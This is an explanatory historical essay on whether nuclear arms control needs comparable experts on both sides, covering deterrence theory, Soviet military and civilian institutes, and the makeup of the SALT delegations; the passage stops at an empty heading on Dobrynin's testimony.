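# Soviet expertise in nuclear arms control, and whether agreements need comparable experts on both sides

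## What the negotiators had to understand

Between 1969 and 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a series of limits on strategic nuclear weapons, the long-range missiles and bombers with which each could strike the other's homeland. American officials came to the talks with a decade of civilian writing to draw on about how such weapons make war more or less likely. On the Soviet side, the armed forces held the facts about weapons, the Academy of Sciences had founded its institute for American studies only in 1967, and diplomats learned much of what they knew from American sources. Can two sides make a sound agreement when only one has a developed body of experts?

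For an agreement to be sound, its limits must make war less likely, and both governments must understand, when they sign, what they are giving up. A treaty can meet one requirement without meeting the other, so it matters what negotiators need to know for each.

### The talks from 1967 to 1991

The American government first proposed talks in December 1966, and the encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties* describes the Soviet government as equivocating until May 1968. At Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, the American Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, explained the dangers of missile defence to a "bemused" Soviet premier, according to the National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability during Middle Cold War* (2021). President Johnson announced on 1 July 1968 that the two countries would negotiate. Seven weeks later Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia, which delayed the talks indefinitely.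 According to Russian Life (2007), Moscow said it was again willing to negotiate on 20 January 1969, the day Richard Nixon took office, and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened that November.

The table is based on summaries by the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, except for the 1974 figures, which come from the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT II)*. In the table, "ABM" refers to anti-ballistic missile systems, which shoot down incoming warheads. "MIRVs" are multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, which allow one missile to carry several warheads, each aimed at a separate target.

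| Agreement | Date | What it limited |
|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty (SALT I) | May 1972 | Missile defences: two sites and 200 interceptors for each country, later one site and 100 |
| Interim Agreement (SALT I) | May 1972 | Missile launchers: 1,054 land-based silos for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union, with ceilings of 710 and 950 submarine launch tubes. No limit on bombers or warheads |
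| Vladivostok framework | November 1974 | 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers for each country, of which 1,320 could have MIRVs |
| SALT II | June 1979 | Missile launchers and heavy bombers: 2,400 for each country, falling to 2,250. The treaty never entered into force |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | December 1987 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, all of which both countries had to destroy |
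| Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) | July 1991 | 1,600 missiles and bombers for each country, carrying no more than 6,000 warheads |

SALT II failed for political reasons. President Carter asked the Senate to set the treaty aside after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, though both governments then promised to keep to its terms. In May 1982, Ronald Reagan proposed talks on actual reductions. The Soviets walked out when American intermediate-range missiles arrived in Europe, and the talks restarted in 1985, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

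Over these two decades the negotiators changed what they counted. SALT I limited launchers, SALT II set a separate limit for launchers of missiles with MIRVs, and START I limited warheads as well (Sokov 2019, *US-Soviet Arms Control During Détente*). The theory that the American side brought to the talks explains why the unit of counting mattered so much.

### Deterrence, stability and the trouble with defence

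Deterrence means discouraging an attack by threatening a response that would harm the attacker more than the attack could benefit it. Wilson (2025), a historian of science, traces the term to criminology, where it described the effect of punishment on would-be offenders, and shows that government lawyers brought it into the nuclear debate in the early 1950s. In 1954 the political scientist William Kaufmann added the condition that a threat deters only if it is credible. For example, a threat to destroy Moscow over a conventional attack on West Berlin would be hard to believe if the United States would lose New York in return.

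By 1967 the American government had turned this into a planning standard. McNamara (1967), in his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech*, defined assured destruction as the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker even after absorbing a surprise first strike. Planners used "first-strike capability" to mean the ability to attack first and eliminate the weapons with which the victim would have retaliated. McNamara said that American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and that 400 of them, delivered on the Soviet Union, would destroy over a third of its population and half of its industry. By those figures, the United States could lose four-fifths of its alert weapons and still meet the standard if the rest reached their targets.

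When both countries can do this, neither gains by striking first, a condition the theorists called strategic stability. They feared a crisis in which one government believed the other was about to attack, or misread a radar signal, and decided that going first was safer. A government can afford to wait if its missiles are in hardened silos or in submarines that the enemy cannot find. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling compared the standoff to an exchange of hostages (Schelling 2005). He drew the uncomfortable conclusion that weapons that could kill civilians but could not reach the enemy's missiles had an advantage, because they gave neither side a reason to shoot first.

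Defences against missiles looked even worse, because they could take away the other side's ability to retaliate. In an example with invented numbers, each side has 1,000 single-warhead missiles, and a first strike with all of them destroys 900 of the victim's. The remaining 100 can still ruin the attacker's largest cities, so neither side has reason to begin. Suppose one side then builds a defence of its cities that can stop 100 warheads. If the other side launches all 1,000 missiles, the defence makes little difference, because 900 warheads get through. But if the defended side strikes first, it can stop all 100 missiles fired in return. The defence is therefore most useful to a government that attacks first, and its opponent, knowing this, has a new reason to fire early in a crisis.

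The opponent can also build more missiles. With 1,100, it would have 200 left after the same attack, and 100 would get past the interceptors. The defended side would have spent a great deal of money to end up back where it started, but it would now face 1,100 missiles instead of 1,000 and have a reason to add some of its own. McNamara called this the "action-reaction phenomenon". In the speech announcing that the United States would deploy a light missile defence, excerpted in the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), he predicted that a heavy one would drive the Soviet Union to enlarge its offensive forces until they cancelled it out.

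MIRVs also upset the calculation, because they let one missile attack several targets. With single warheads, the attacker in the illustration has to use all 1,000 of its missiles to destroy 900. With three warheads on each, it can aim one warhead at every missile the victim has by using 334 missiles, and keep 666 in reserve. Limiting the number of launchers doesn't prevent this. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* notes that the Interim Agreement left both countries free to put MIRVs on the missiles it allowed them. The ABM Treaty followed the theory much more closely. The Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* explains that each country could defend its capital and one missile field, at least 1,300 kilometres apart, so that neither could build a nationwide defence and each side's retaliatory missiles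 could still get through.

Many people, including some American generals, thought all this perverse. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, a study of how arms control ideas spread, cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg on why most senior officers found the theory "odd". It seemed to imply that American forces should perhaps not aim at Soviet missiles, and that the country should perhaps not defend its own cities even if it could. Donald Brennan of the Hudson Institute rejected that conclusion in *For the ABM* (1969). He wanted both countries to build massive defences that would save lives, in place of a system that protected missiles and left the population hostage. "We should prefer live Americans to dead Russians," he wrote, a line The Atlas Society's *The Moral Necessity of Missile Defense* quotes with approval. Wildavsky (1969), in *The Politics of ABM*, observed that people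 who had believed in nuclear deterrence now led the challenge to it, while its former sceptics on the left had become its firmest defenders.

Brennan's position is stronger than the illustration makes it look. If both sides could stop 1,000 warheads, none would get through and neither would gain by striking first. The danger comes from a partial defence, which could stop a weakened retaliation but not a full attack. Interceptors placed around missile silos, however, strengthen retaliation by saving some of the victim's missiles, which is how the Nixon administration justified Safeguard, its ABM system. Much of the quarrel therefore depended on whether one side's engineers could add interceptors faster and more cheaply than the other side could add warheads, a question that reasoning about deterrence could not settle.

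### Four kinds of expertise

The ABM dispute involved several kinds of knowledge, which are useful to separate because a government can have a lot of one kind and little of another.

*Facts about weapons* include how many missiles a country has, how accurate they are, how well its silos can withstand attack and what its interceptors can hit. Soldiers, weapons designers and intelligence agencies know these facts and usually keep them secret.

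*Strategic theory* is reasoning about how nuclear forces deter, threaten or tempt an opponent. Technical knowledge of a missile is not enough to judge whether it makes the world safer. Schelling insisted that "it takes a good deal of strategic analysis" to tell whether a given limit is good or bad, and that counting weapons would seldom settle the question. Missile submarines, for example, look reassuring if their main merit is that they can survive an attack, but alarming if it is that they can creep close to the enemy's coast and fire without warning. Schelling also acknowledged that experts would disagree, that their analysis would be out of date within a year or so, and that the two countries might judge the same technical point differently. Sokov gives an example of such a difference. American theorists classed submarines as the most stabilising weapon, which suited a country with open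 coasts on two oceans but suited the Soviet Union much less, because most of its naval bases had only restricted access to the open sea. In Sokov's judgement, the two countries never shared a theory of stability beyond some vague general ideas, and had to improvise for each treaty.

*Techniques of verification* are ways to check whether the other side is complying. For the ABM Treaty, each country relied on its own satellites and other sensors, and Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* adds that a joint Standing Consultative Commission oversaw compliance. The INF Treaty introduced on-site inspection, and START I added the exchange of data from missile flight tests. Technical discoveries could quickly change what seemed verifiable. Schelling recalled that during the test-ban talks of the late 1950s, somebody discovered a way to muffle an underground explosion between two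 conferences, and a ban that had seemed possible to police then looked much harder to enforce.

*Skill in negotiation* covers drafting, timing and assembling packages. Schelling thought that a measure small enough to analyse properly would often favour one side too plainly to be acceptable, whereas the biases in a larger package would tend to cancel. His distinction between informal restraint and written treaties bears on whether the two sides need equal experts. When two rivals hold back informally, each must understand the idea behind what the other is doing, or the restraint collapses. The parties to a written treaty can agree on its terms without agreeing on principles, and even without a meeting of minds there may have been "a meeting of words". If that is right, a government with little strategic theory could still sign a clear treaty and keep it, though it would have more trouble working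 out beforehand whether the treaty was in its interest.

### The American strategists of the 1960s

By 1969 the United States had civilians who specialised in each of these subjects. In *Moscow's Defense Intellectuals*, a paper written in January 1970, Lambeth (1990) found that some worked in government, up to the level of White House adviser, others at contract research organisations such as the RAND Corporation and the Institute for Defense Analyses, and the rest at universities. They assumed that the methods of economics and the natural sciences would work as well on military problems as on any others. At RAND in the 1950s the mathematician Albert Wohlstetter had studied how easily an enemy could destroy American bombers and missiles on the ground, and this became the field's central worry. Physicists advised the president through a science committee, and from 1961 the government had a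 dedicated Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

These people read and argued with one another in public. *Arms Control* (1960), an issue of the journal Daedalus, included Schelling on stability, a physicist on inspection techniques and Senator Hubert Humphrey on how government should organise for the subject. By Adler's account, an enlarged edition sold out a printing of 20,000 copies, which was unheard of for such a specialised work. A year later Schelling and Morton Halperin brought the ideas together in *Strategy and Arms Control*, which, as Arms Control Wonk (2019) recounts, gave arms control three aims: to avoid a war neither side wants, to cut the costs and risks of the arms race, and to limit the violence if war came. Published ideas could reach policy very directly. Freedman and Michaels (2019), in *Assured Destruction*, note that Halperin drafted McNamara's 1967 speech.

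Adler calls this group an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about cause and effect and about which policies would do good, and whom governments consult because of their reputation for expertise. The members did not have to agree on everything. Adler describes several factions with common ground against outside rivals. Brennan, who had edited one of the field's founding collections, wanted the large defences that most of his colleagues opposed.

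In a 2025 Harvard Gazette interview, *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren't peacemakers we thought they were*, Wilson argues that these advisers also represented powerful institutions, including weapons contractors, and often used stability to justify policies they preferred for other reasons. He points out that strategists were calling for better protection of American bombers and missiles before they had a theory of stability to explain why. This order does not make the theory false, and the arithmetic of the first strike is the same whoever funds the analysis. But a Soviet official who heard Americans argue from stability had good reason to ask whose weapons the argument favoured, and would have needed some strategic theory to find out.

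## Where Soviet experts worked and who decided policy

In 1970, a Soviet official could look for that kind of help in several places. Lambeth, then a doctoral student at Harvard, searched that January for Soviet counterparts to the American strategists and sorted the people he found into five groups. He relied on what they had published in military newspapers, scholarly journals and books, and on a little hearsay about who knew whom. Such evidence is good for learning what people thought and where they worked but, as Lambeth acknowledged, much weaker for learning whether anyone in power listened to them.

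### Officers who wrote about nuclear war

Lambeth's military strategists were senior officers whose job was to theorise about war. They worked close to the top of the Soviet armed forces, in the military academies and the General Staff, which was the forces' planning body. Marshal Vasily Sokolovskii, who died in 1968, had edited *Military Strategy*, which Soviet and American readers considered the fullest statement of Soviet military thought in three decades. In 1966 he and a fellow officer proposed a joint political and military planning group modelled on the US National Security Council, and military research institutes like RAND.

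The strategists disagreed about what nuclear weapons were good for. Colonel General Lomov put missiles at the centre of Soviet strategy, while Marshal Rotmistrov warned against giving up large conventional armies. Major General Nikolai Talenskii wrote in 1965 that there was no more dangerous illusion than the belief that nuclear war could still serve political ends. Yet in 1964 he had argued for missile defence, which McNamara considered destabilising. Deterrence works only if the enemy is rational, and Talenskii did not want his country's survival to depend on American good intentions when it could build some protection of its own. This was still broadly the official Soviet position on missile defence in early 1970. Talenskii plainly understood deterrence but, like Brennan, disagreed with McNamara about how far to trust it.

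The military philosophers were less senior, mostly colonels who taught at the academies, and they dominated the military press during the 1960s. Roman Kolkowicz of RAND called them "Red hawks". They held that a country could win a nuclear war, that the Soviet Union needed superiority over the United States, and that arms control agreements with the West were undesirable. Lieutenant Colonel Yevgenii Rybkin argued in 1965 that deterrence might fail, and that the damage to the country would then depend on how quickly Soviet forces could stop the enemy's attack. He concluded that superior forces, including missile defences, would save lives. He also attacked Talenskii, whose view he thought would lead to "moral disarmament". A year later Colonel Bondarenko added that a new weapon, developed in secret and revealed suddenly, could quickly change the balance of forces. Anyone who accepted both arguments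 would see little use in a treaty that capped Soviet forces or opened them to inspection.

The Party leadership objected, and in January 1967 the army newspaper *Krasnaia zvezda* rebuked Rybkin by name. But nobody silenced him, and in September 1968 he wrote that negotiations between opposed social systems could not bring disarmament. Lambeth suspected that generals who shared these views were protecting the colonels and using them to test opinion. He had no proof, though the British scholar John Erickson, who had interviewed leading General Staff officers, reportedly thought much the same. If they were right, the Red hawks had more support in the high command than any civilian scholar did.

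Lambeth could find out least about the military systems analysts, who used mathematics and computers to compare weapons and plan forces. In the United States, McNamara's civilians had made such work prominent and often used it against the armed services. The Soviet analysts were officers and apparently worked closely with the General Staff, so their calculations would have strengthened the military's case. In 1967 Major General Sushko and Lieutenant Colonel Kondratkov published a volume whose contributors recommended game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what an opponent does. They described two cunning opponents, each of whom profits from the other's blunders. Lambeth noticed that they left out the part of the theory about opponents who also have common interests, which is the part that matters for arms control.

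Some Party leaders may have wanted a civilian manager like Robert McNamara to run the Defence Ministry. After Defence Minister Rodion Malinovskii died in March 1967, there were rumours in Moscow that Dmitri Ustinov, a civilian who managed the defence industry, would succeed him. After two weeks and a closed meeting of Party and military leaders, the post went to Marshal Andrei Grechko. If there was a dispute over the appointment, the marshals won it, though Lambeth admitted that his evidence for one was circumstantial.

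### The Academy's institutes

Civilian expertise developed late. In 1950 *Pravda* demanded that Soviet writing about capitalist economies serve as "a bill of indictment", according to Schwartz's *Soviet Perceptions of the United States* (1980). Party leaders did not ask for a more objective picture of the outside world until the mid-1950s, after Stalin's death. The Academy of Sciences founded the Institute of World Economy and International Relations (IMEMO) in 1956, and the economist Nikolai Inozemtsev directed it during SALT. The Academy's institute for American studies, usually called ISKAN, dates from November 1967 and added Canada to its name in 1974, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Unmasking Moscow's "Institute of the U.S.A."*, a hostile account by a Soviet defector.

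ISKAN's director, Georgy Arbatov, joined the Red Army in 1941 and spent almost three years at the front with a battalion of Katyusha rocket launchers. Severe tuberculosis ended his service, and he then studied international relations in Moscow, according to the journal article *On the 100th Anniversary since the Birth of G.A. Arbatov* (2023). His institute's task was to explain how the United States worked. The first issue of its journal, in January 1970, contained articles on American management techniques, the politics of the supersonic airliner and the political role of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It also carried the start of a translation of Theodore White's book on the 1968 presidential election. In an essay for the issue, Inozemtsev put the United States' share of the capitalist world's industrial output at 44.2 per cent and saw no capitalist rival catching up soon.

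Arbatov's staff traced American policy to a contest among institutions and interest groups, some more reasonable than others, whereas the older Soviet view was that Wall Street ran the country. Lambeth saw that if Washington contained "sober forces" as well as "madmen", to use the Soviet terms, an agreement with the sober ones might be worth having.

The civilians who wrote on international relations, many of them at IMEMO, came closer to strategic theory. They read American strategists closely, reviewed them in their own journals and picked up much of the vocabulary of Schelling and Henry Kissinger. Soviet publishers also published translations of American works, including the economist Klaus Knorr's book on the war potential of nations. In 1964 the historian N. Nikol'skii reversed Knorr's concept, proposing to measure a country's power by its "peace potential", its ability to deter a war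 rather than win one.

Two years later G. Gerasimov attacked the pursuit of superiority outright in the Moscow journal *International Affairs*. He wrote that an army with more sabres, tanks, aircraft or infantry divisions has a better chance, but that extra nuclear missiles do no good if the victim of an attack can still destroy the attacker. He concluded that even the weaker power can deter the stronger. McNamara gave his speech on assured destruction, which used much the same reasoning, more than a year later.

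Gerasimov's argument, however, depends on how many Soviet missiles would survive an American attack, and he did not give that number. Without it, no one can say that the Soviet Union has enough missiles. A general who disagreed could always reply that the scholar had not seen the figures.

The most visible centre of arms control research was a disarmament group at IMEMO under Igor Glagolev, who had visited RAND several times. Glagolev had no powerful patron, so he had to be more careful than Rybkin about what he advocated. Lambeth found little sign of any larger centre. The Soviet Union had no equivalent of the American Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and no community of specialists like the one in American universities. Proposals had not necessarily come from experts. A Soviet official who had read an American book on Khrushchev's motives for disarmament said its author tried too hard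 to find logic in proposals that middle-ranking diplomats had turned out "perfunctorily".

### What institute staff could see

By the late 1960s IMEMO and ISKAN were setting up departments for the military side of international relations. In testimony to Congress, *The Military Dimension in the Making of Soviet Foreign and Defense Policy* (1977), the RAND analyst Thomas Wolfe reported that each institute chose a former General Staff officer with an academic degree as its department's first head: Colonel V. M. Kulish at IMEMO and Colonel V. V. Larionov at ISKAN. Other retired or seconded officers joined them, and most apparently stayed in contact with the General Staff and the Defence Ministry. These men knew a good deal about Soviet forces from their earlier careers and may have learned more from old colleagues.

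Some people at the institutes knew secrets but did not necessarily have permission to use them. As far as Wolfe could tell, nobody authorised or asked either institute to analyse Soviet strategic problems. In 1973 an American asked a department head at one of the Academy's institutes whether his staff contributed directly to SALT planning. He answered that they did not work on plans for limiting strategic arms, and said, "That is Marshal Grechko's province."

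Galina Orionova, who defected in London after ten years at ISKAN, said that research there consisted of paraphrasing American publications that were on open sale in the United States but classified as secret in Moscow. She also said that many of her colleagues were children of the Party elite, and that payday was the only time they all came to work. Her account comes from a magazine interview, as retold in *Habits of the Soviet Dinosaur*, a newspaper column whose writer had no sympathy for the institute. Her remark about payday may be unfair, but her description of the research fits Wolfe's account, since people who are not allowed to study their own country's forces are left with foreign publications.

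Western specialists disagreed about the quality of the institutes' work. Schwartz cites the historian Robert Byrnes, who called the standard of scholarship "incredibly low", and the political scientist Hannes Adomeit, who thought the institutes' writers increasingly discussed American politics on its merits. Schwartz found the writing better informed than anything the Soviet Union had published before, but warned that original passages were rare amid the Party orthodoxy. The Heritage Foundation regarded ISKAN as an arm of Soviet intelligence and disinformation. That charge does not settle how much ISKAN's staff knew, because an institute can mislead foreigners and still inform its own government.

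Their influence is even harder to judge. Wolfe believed that the institutes also wrote unpublished studies for the Foreign and Defence Ministries, Brezhnev's private office and the Party's Central Committee. Some observers thought these studies gave the leadership a useful second view of the United States alongside intelligence reports, while others thought policymakers had little to do with the researchers. Most agreed that the directors had more influence than their staffs. Inozemtsev and Arbatov were both candidate members of the Central Committee, and Brezhnev reputedly listened to Arbatov. Arbatov could tell him what the Americans were likely to accept, but neither his staff nor his official duties equipped him to say which missiles the Soviet Union could spare.

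### The scientists

The physicists and engineers had the technical knowledge that the institutes lacked. Some were military officers, such as Major General G. I. Pokrovskii, a nuclear physicist who wrote a widely read book on technology in modern war in 1956. He was the first to explain publicly in the Soviet Union how missile defence might work. Lambeth assumed that both the General Staff and the political leadership consulted men like him about weapons and arms control.

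The civilian scientists tended to be more liberal. One of them, Andrei Sakharov, was a leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb. In a 1968 essay, he reviewed the ways missiles could get past a defence and concluded that nobody could stop a massive attack. He added that the first blow in a nuclear war might make years of work on missile defence worthless. He thought the Soviet Union and the United States were close enough in technology and wealth that neither could attack without almost certain retaliation, whether or not they built defences. He therefore proposed a moratorium on ABM systems, which would save money and show a desire to cooperate.

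Sakharov had to circulate his essay through underground channels. The government wanted his expertise in physics and had not authorised him to comment on strategy. According to Wolfe, leaders had usually invited senior scientists to give professional advice as individuals and had not expected political judgements from them. By the 1970s, some scientists may have had a broader role.

Scientists did take part in SALT. Lambeth describes earlier Soviet disarmament delegations as mostly Foreign Ministry propagandists, but the team that went to Helsinki in November 1969 included many people from the military and scientific establishment. Among them were Academician Aleksandr Shchukin, an expert on radar and missile guidance with a general's rank, and Petr Pleshakov, a deputy minister of the radio industry. Western analysts had not come across these men before. Lambeth took their presence as a sign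 that the Party knew how complicated the subject was and wanted all the expert advice it could get. He also had the impression that Moscow was controlling the delegation tightly.

### How a position reached the Politburo

In *The Big Five*, Savel'yev and Detinov (1995) describe the bodies behind the delegation, drawing on their own part in the process from 1969 to 1991. In 1969 the Politburo, the Party's ruling committee, set up a commission, later known as the Big Five, to supervise the negotiations. Its working body was an interagency group called "the Five", or the Little Five in many Western accounts. The institutions represented were the Central Committee, the Defence Ministry, the Foreign Ministry, the KGB and the Military-Industrial Commission, which coordinated weapons production. These arrangements were so secret that in 1977 Wolfe could report only that some observers believed a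 joint SALT group of some kind existed.

The table combines Wolfe's reconstruction with what Soviet officials said after the Cold War.

| Body | Part in arms control policy | Access to data on Soviet weapons |
|---|---|---|
| General Staff | Drafted most of the substance of Soviet positions | Held the data on forces and war plans |
| Defence industry and the Military-Industrial Commission | Designed and built the weapons under negotiation | Held the data on designs and production |
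| Foreign Ministry | Led the delegation and handled the diplomatic side | Saw fragments |
| Little Five | Worked out positions among the agencies | Depended on its military and industrial members |
| Big Five | Supervised the negotiations for the Politburo | Depended on its military and industrial members |
| Politburo | Took the final decision | Received what the agencies sent up |
| IMEMO and ISKAN | Interpreted American policy | Had no official access |

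Soviet arms control proposals normally began with the military. Wolfe thought that officers in the General Staff's Main Operations Directorate drafted them. The same directorate wrote the war plans and chose the targets, so its officers could see exactly how a proposed limit would affect those plans, and they had a reason to prefer limits that left them unchanged. In 2024 CNA, an American defence research organisation, still described the directorate as the centre of Russian expertise on nuclear planning.

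The defence industry had its own interests to protect. Its ministries ran most military research as well as production, and Wolfe counted about 250 years of combined experience among their eight ministers. L. V. Smirnov, the chairman of the Military-Industrial Commission, took part in the high-level bargaining with Kissinger in May 1972, apparently with considerable authority.

For *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (1995), Hines interviewed former Soviet officers, officials and industrial managers after the Cold War. He concluded that the industrialists had more say than the General Staff over which weapons the country built, and especially over how many. The interviewee he relied on most was a General Staff officer, who might well have preferred to blame excessive arsenals on the factories, though Hines also spoke to people from industry. If he is right, the General Staff controlled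 the information about Soviet forces without fully controlling their size, and the limits its officers defended at SALT partly protected programmes that industry had pushed through.

The Foreign Ministry took part in policymaking through the Little Five. Its disarmament section was Moscow's closest equivalent to the American arms control agency, though much smaller. Anatoly Dobrynin, the long-serving Soviet ambassador in Washington, said at a 1994 conference that Georgy Kornienko, a senior diplomat who sat in the Little Five, knew somewhat more than his colleagues but not everything. He also recalled that "the military people developed our positions", according to the transcript held by the National Security Archive.

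Dobrynin later became a Party secretary and took part in the commission's discussions, alongside Sokolov from the Defence Ministry and Kryuchkov from the KGB. He said the soldiers impressed on the others that they had all the knowledge. Dobrynin could have voted against an officer who told him that one missile should count for five of another type, but he had no argument to offer in reply.

Disputes not settled at these stages went to the Politburo, which could reject anything. By Brezhnev's account, it seldom voted. It looked for consensus and gave hard cases to a small group of members. Wolfe believed that members usually deferred to colleagues with expertise in the subject. Brezhnev also chaired a Defence Council in which the high command met political leaders, though outsiders knew little about how it worked. From 1973, Grechko and the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, were both full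 members of the Politburo, so each could defend his ministry's view there. Gromyko's promotion gave the diplomats more influence but did not give them access to the General Staff's files.

A Soviet leader who doubted the General Staff's figures had nobody else to ask, so the Politburo could reject its marshals' proposals but was badly placed to work out an alternative. Wolfe knew of no significant military specialist in Brezhnev's private office. The Central Committee had departments for defence production and for the political education of soldiers, but none for military policy as a whole. All twelve deputy defence ministers were military officers. An American president, by contrast, had civilian advisers whose views he could weigh against those of the Joint Chiefs.

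The leadership could still overrule the military, and it entered SALT despite the objections of the Red hawks and the doubts of many senior officers. Lambeth thought it did so mainly because of the cost of the arms race and a sense that both countries already had enough weapons to deter each other, and that Premier Kosygin's personal commitment to arms control also played a part. The decision to negotiate was therefore political, and the military had its greatest influence over what the Soviet side would offer.

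CNA presents the Big Five and Little Five as a model of a "fully engaged" process that Russia has since lost. Despite his complaints, Dobrynin also said the commission had done the diplomats a great service. Before it existed, they had no regular place to put their questions. The commission brought the agencies together but did not make them share what they knew, and CNA notes that the military's influence depends partly on its ability to monopolise information.

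### Why the military kept the data to itself

Soviet secrecy had a long history, but in the 1960s the officers also had an argument for keeping civilians out. Khrushchev had said openly in 1959 that he did not trust generals' advice on strategic questions. In February 1965, a few months after his fall, the Chief of the General Staff, Marshal Matvei Zakharov, hit back at people "who lack even a remote relationship to military strategy". He argued that amateurs had badly harmed the country by overruling professionals before the German invasion. Soviet military theorists had shown that the army needed well-equipped mechanised units, but the political leaders ignored them, and most of the mechanised corps went into the war without their full equipment.

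That was a powerful example for Soviet readers in 1965. It shows that leaders need to hear professional advice, but it isn't a reason to exclude other advice. Lambeth thought nuclear weapons had greatly strengthened the case for other advice. The main purpose of strategy had become to prevent a war, and decisions about weapons now involved foreign policy and the economy. Officers could learn those subjects, but not from running an army.

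In practice, the rule against sharing information applied even to the government's own negotiators. At SALT, the senior Soviet officer, General Nikolai Ogarkov, objected when Americans discussed Soviet weapons with his civilian colleagues. The divide extended beyond hardware, according to Dobrynin's testimony in *SALT II and the Growth of Mistrust* (Savranskaya and Welch, 1994). He said the General Staff discussed how and when to use nuclear weapons, but the Foreign Ministry did not.

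Such a monopoly lasts only while political leaders tolerate it. *Who is in Charge?* (Podvig, 2002) describes how President Putin negotiated the Moscow Treaty on strategic weapons in 2001 and 2002. This time the uniformed military was not kept informed. Less than two weeks before the signing, a senior officer on the Russian delegation still believed the treaty would limit how many stored warheads the United States could put back on its missiles. The diplomats were in only a slightly better position, since they worked on the wording but had no authority over the substance.

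### An intelligentsia without access

In 1970 Lambeth concluded that a Soviet defence intelligentsia had come into being. Its members knew Western strategic thought well, and he expected the leadership to need them more and more. He wrote that they were "here to stay". When RAND released the study in January 1990, he added a gloomier preface. For most of the intervening twenty years, he wrote, the Defence Ministry and the General Staff had kept civilian analysts out of decisions on doctrine, force requirements and resource needs, and to a considerable degree out of those on arms control positions too. Civilians had begun to challenge them successfully only under Gorbachev.

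The later judgement does not refute Lambeth's evidence, since Gerasimov and Nikol'skii did write what he said they had written. But a scholar can publish a good argument against superiority without affecting any missile programme. Lambeth himself noted at the time that military writers had the high command behind them, and that the civilians were already less visible under Brezhnev and Kosygin than they had been under Khrushchev. He was wrong to expect that the complexity of nuclear weapons would make the Party share policymaking with more kinds of specialists. The Party did need specialists, but it mostly continued to rely on those in the General Staff and the defence industry.

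The Soviet Union had excellent weapons designers, officers who could model a nuclear exchange, and scholars who could explain why superiority was pointless, but it had no place like RAND where they could work on the same problem. Gerasimov knew the theory but did not have the figures, which the General Staff's analysts had. Those analysts worked for an institution that was preparing to fight a war and had little reason to ask how few missiles would be enough. Sakharov could have brought the theory and the figures together, but he had to publish underground.

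Separation had therefore left too few people who could test how a proposal would affect stability, given the actual forces of both sides. Hines gives a reason to think that even such experts might have changed little, since factories and ministries seem to have driven the size of the Soviet arsenal more than strategic reasoning did. Such experts could at least have told the Politburo how useful a given limit would be.

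The talks themselves reduced some of the separation between diplomats and the military. By 1977 Wolfe thought that eight years of preparing positions and arguing with Americans had probably taught Soviet diplomats strategic knowledge that almost no one outside the military had once had.

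## What the gap looked like in the SALT negotiations

The Soviet delegation that met the Americans in Helsinki on 17 November 1969 included diplomats, military officers and weapons engineers, whose institutions did not share information with each other at home. The two countries' ambassadors gave a joint party, which Time's *Smiles and Suspicion at SALT* (1969) called a unique display of cordiality. But General Royal Allison, the senior American officer, remembered the talks as cold, with each side mostly trying to work out what the other wanted.

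### The two delegations

Vladimir Semenov, a deputy foreign minister, led the Soviet delegation and read out its formal statements. His American counterpart, Gerard Smith, wanted to explore possible compromises with him in private, but Semenov refused and told two of his aides to hold those conversations with Raymond Garthoff, the American delegation's executive secretary. In an oral history, the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training's *Ambassador Raymond L. Garthoff* (1998), Garthoff said this was because Semenov had little expertise in some of the subjects and because it was safer for him if the words came from an aide he could disown.

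General Nikolai Ogarkov had the knowledge and standing to speak about forces and doctrine. Allison soon concluded that he represented both the General Staff and the defence minister, Marshal Grechko. In WGBH's *Strategic Arms Limitation*, an interview for American public television, Allison described a highly intelligent officer who had hardly ever left the Soviet Union and liked to ask him what Japan and America were like. Aleksandr Shchukin and Petr Pleshakov, the specialists whose arrival had surprised Western analysts, knew about radar and missile guidance, on which any limit on missile defence would depend. The diplomats under Semenov could draft and probe, but they depended on the officers for facts about Soviet missiles.

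| Field | Soviet delegation | American delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Head | Vladimir Semenov, deputy foreign minister | Gerard Smith, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency |
| Armed forces | General Nikolai Ogarkov | General Royal Allison, for the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Civilian defence officials | None: the Defence Ministry had no civilian layer | Paul Nitze, for the Secretary of Defense |
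| Science and industry | Aleksandr Shchukin, Petr Pleshakov | Harold Brown, a physicist and university president |
| Diplomacy | Foreign Ministry staff, among them Oleg Grinevsky | Llewellyn Thompson, later Jeff Parsons |

Smith treated his five delegates as a group and usually showed them even the private messages that Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, thought were going to Smith alone. Garthoff brought the American delegation expertise in Soviet military doctrine, a subject that Soviet diplomats later admitted they knew almost nothing about. He had written his Yale dissertation on it, using research he did at RAND, and had published it as a book in 1953.

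The Americans did not all believe the same theory, though. Allison said he had never accepted the phrase "mutual assured destruction", which he attributed to academics. The Joint Chiefs also opposed limits on MIRVs, partly because they needed the extra warheads to cover their targets. On such questions, Allison may have had more in common with Ogarkov than with the strategists whose books the Soviet institutes were reading.

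The two sides began without a common vocabulary. Allison pointed out that until then, a Soviet official who discussed these matters with an American would have been committing something tantamount to treason. The Americans had given the names of their missiles, the Minuteman, the Titan and the Polaris, and a young captain on Allison's staff once asked a Soviet officer what his country called its own. The officer said they had no names. When the captain asked how his friends knew which missile he was talking about, the officer looked up at the sky and said, "They know."

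### Dobrynin's testimony

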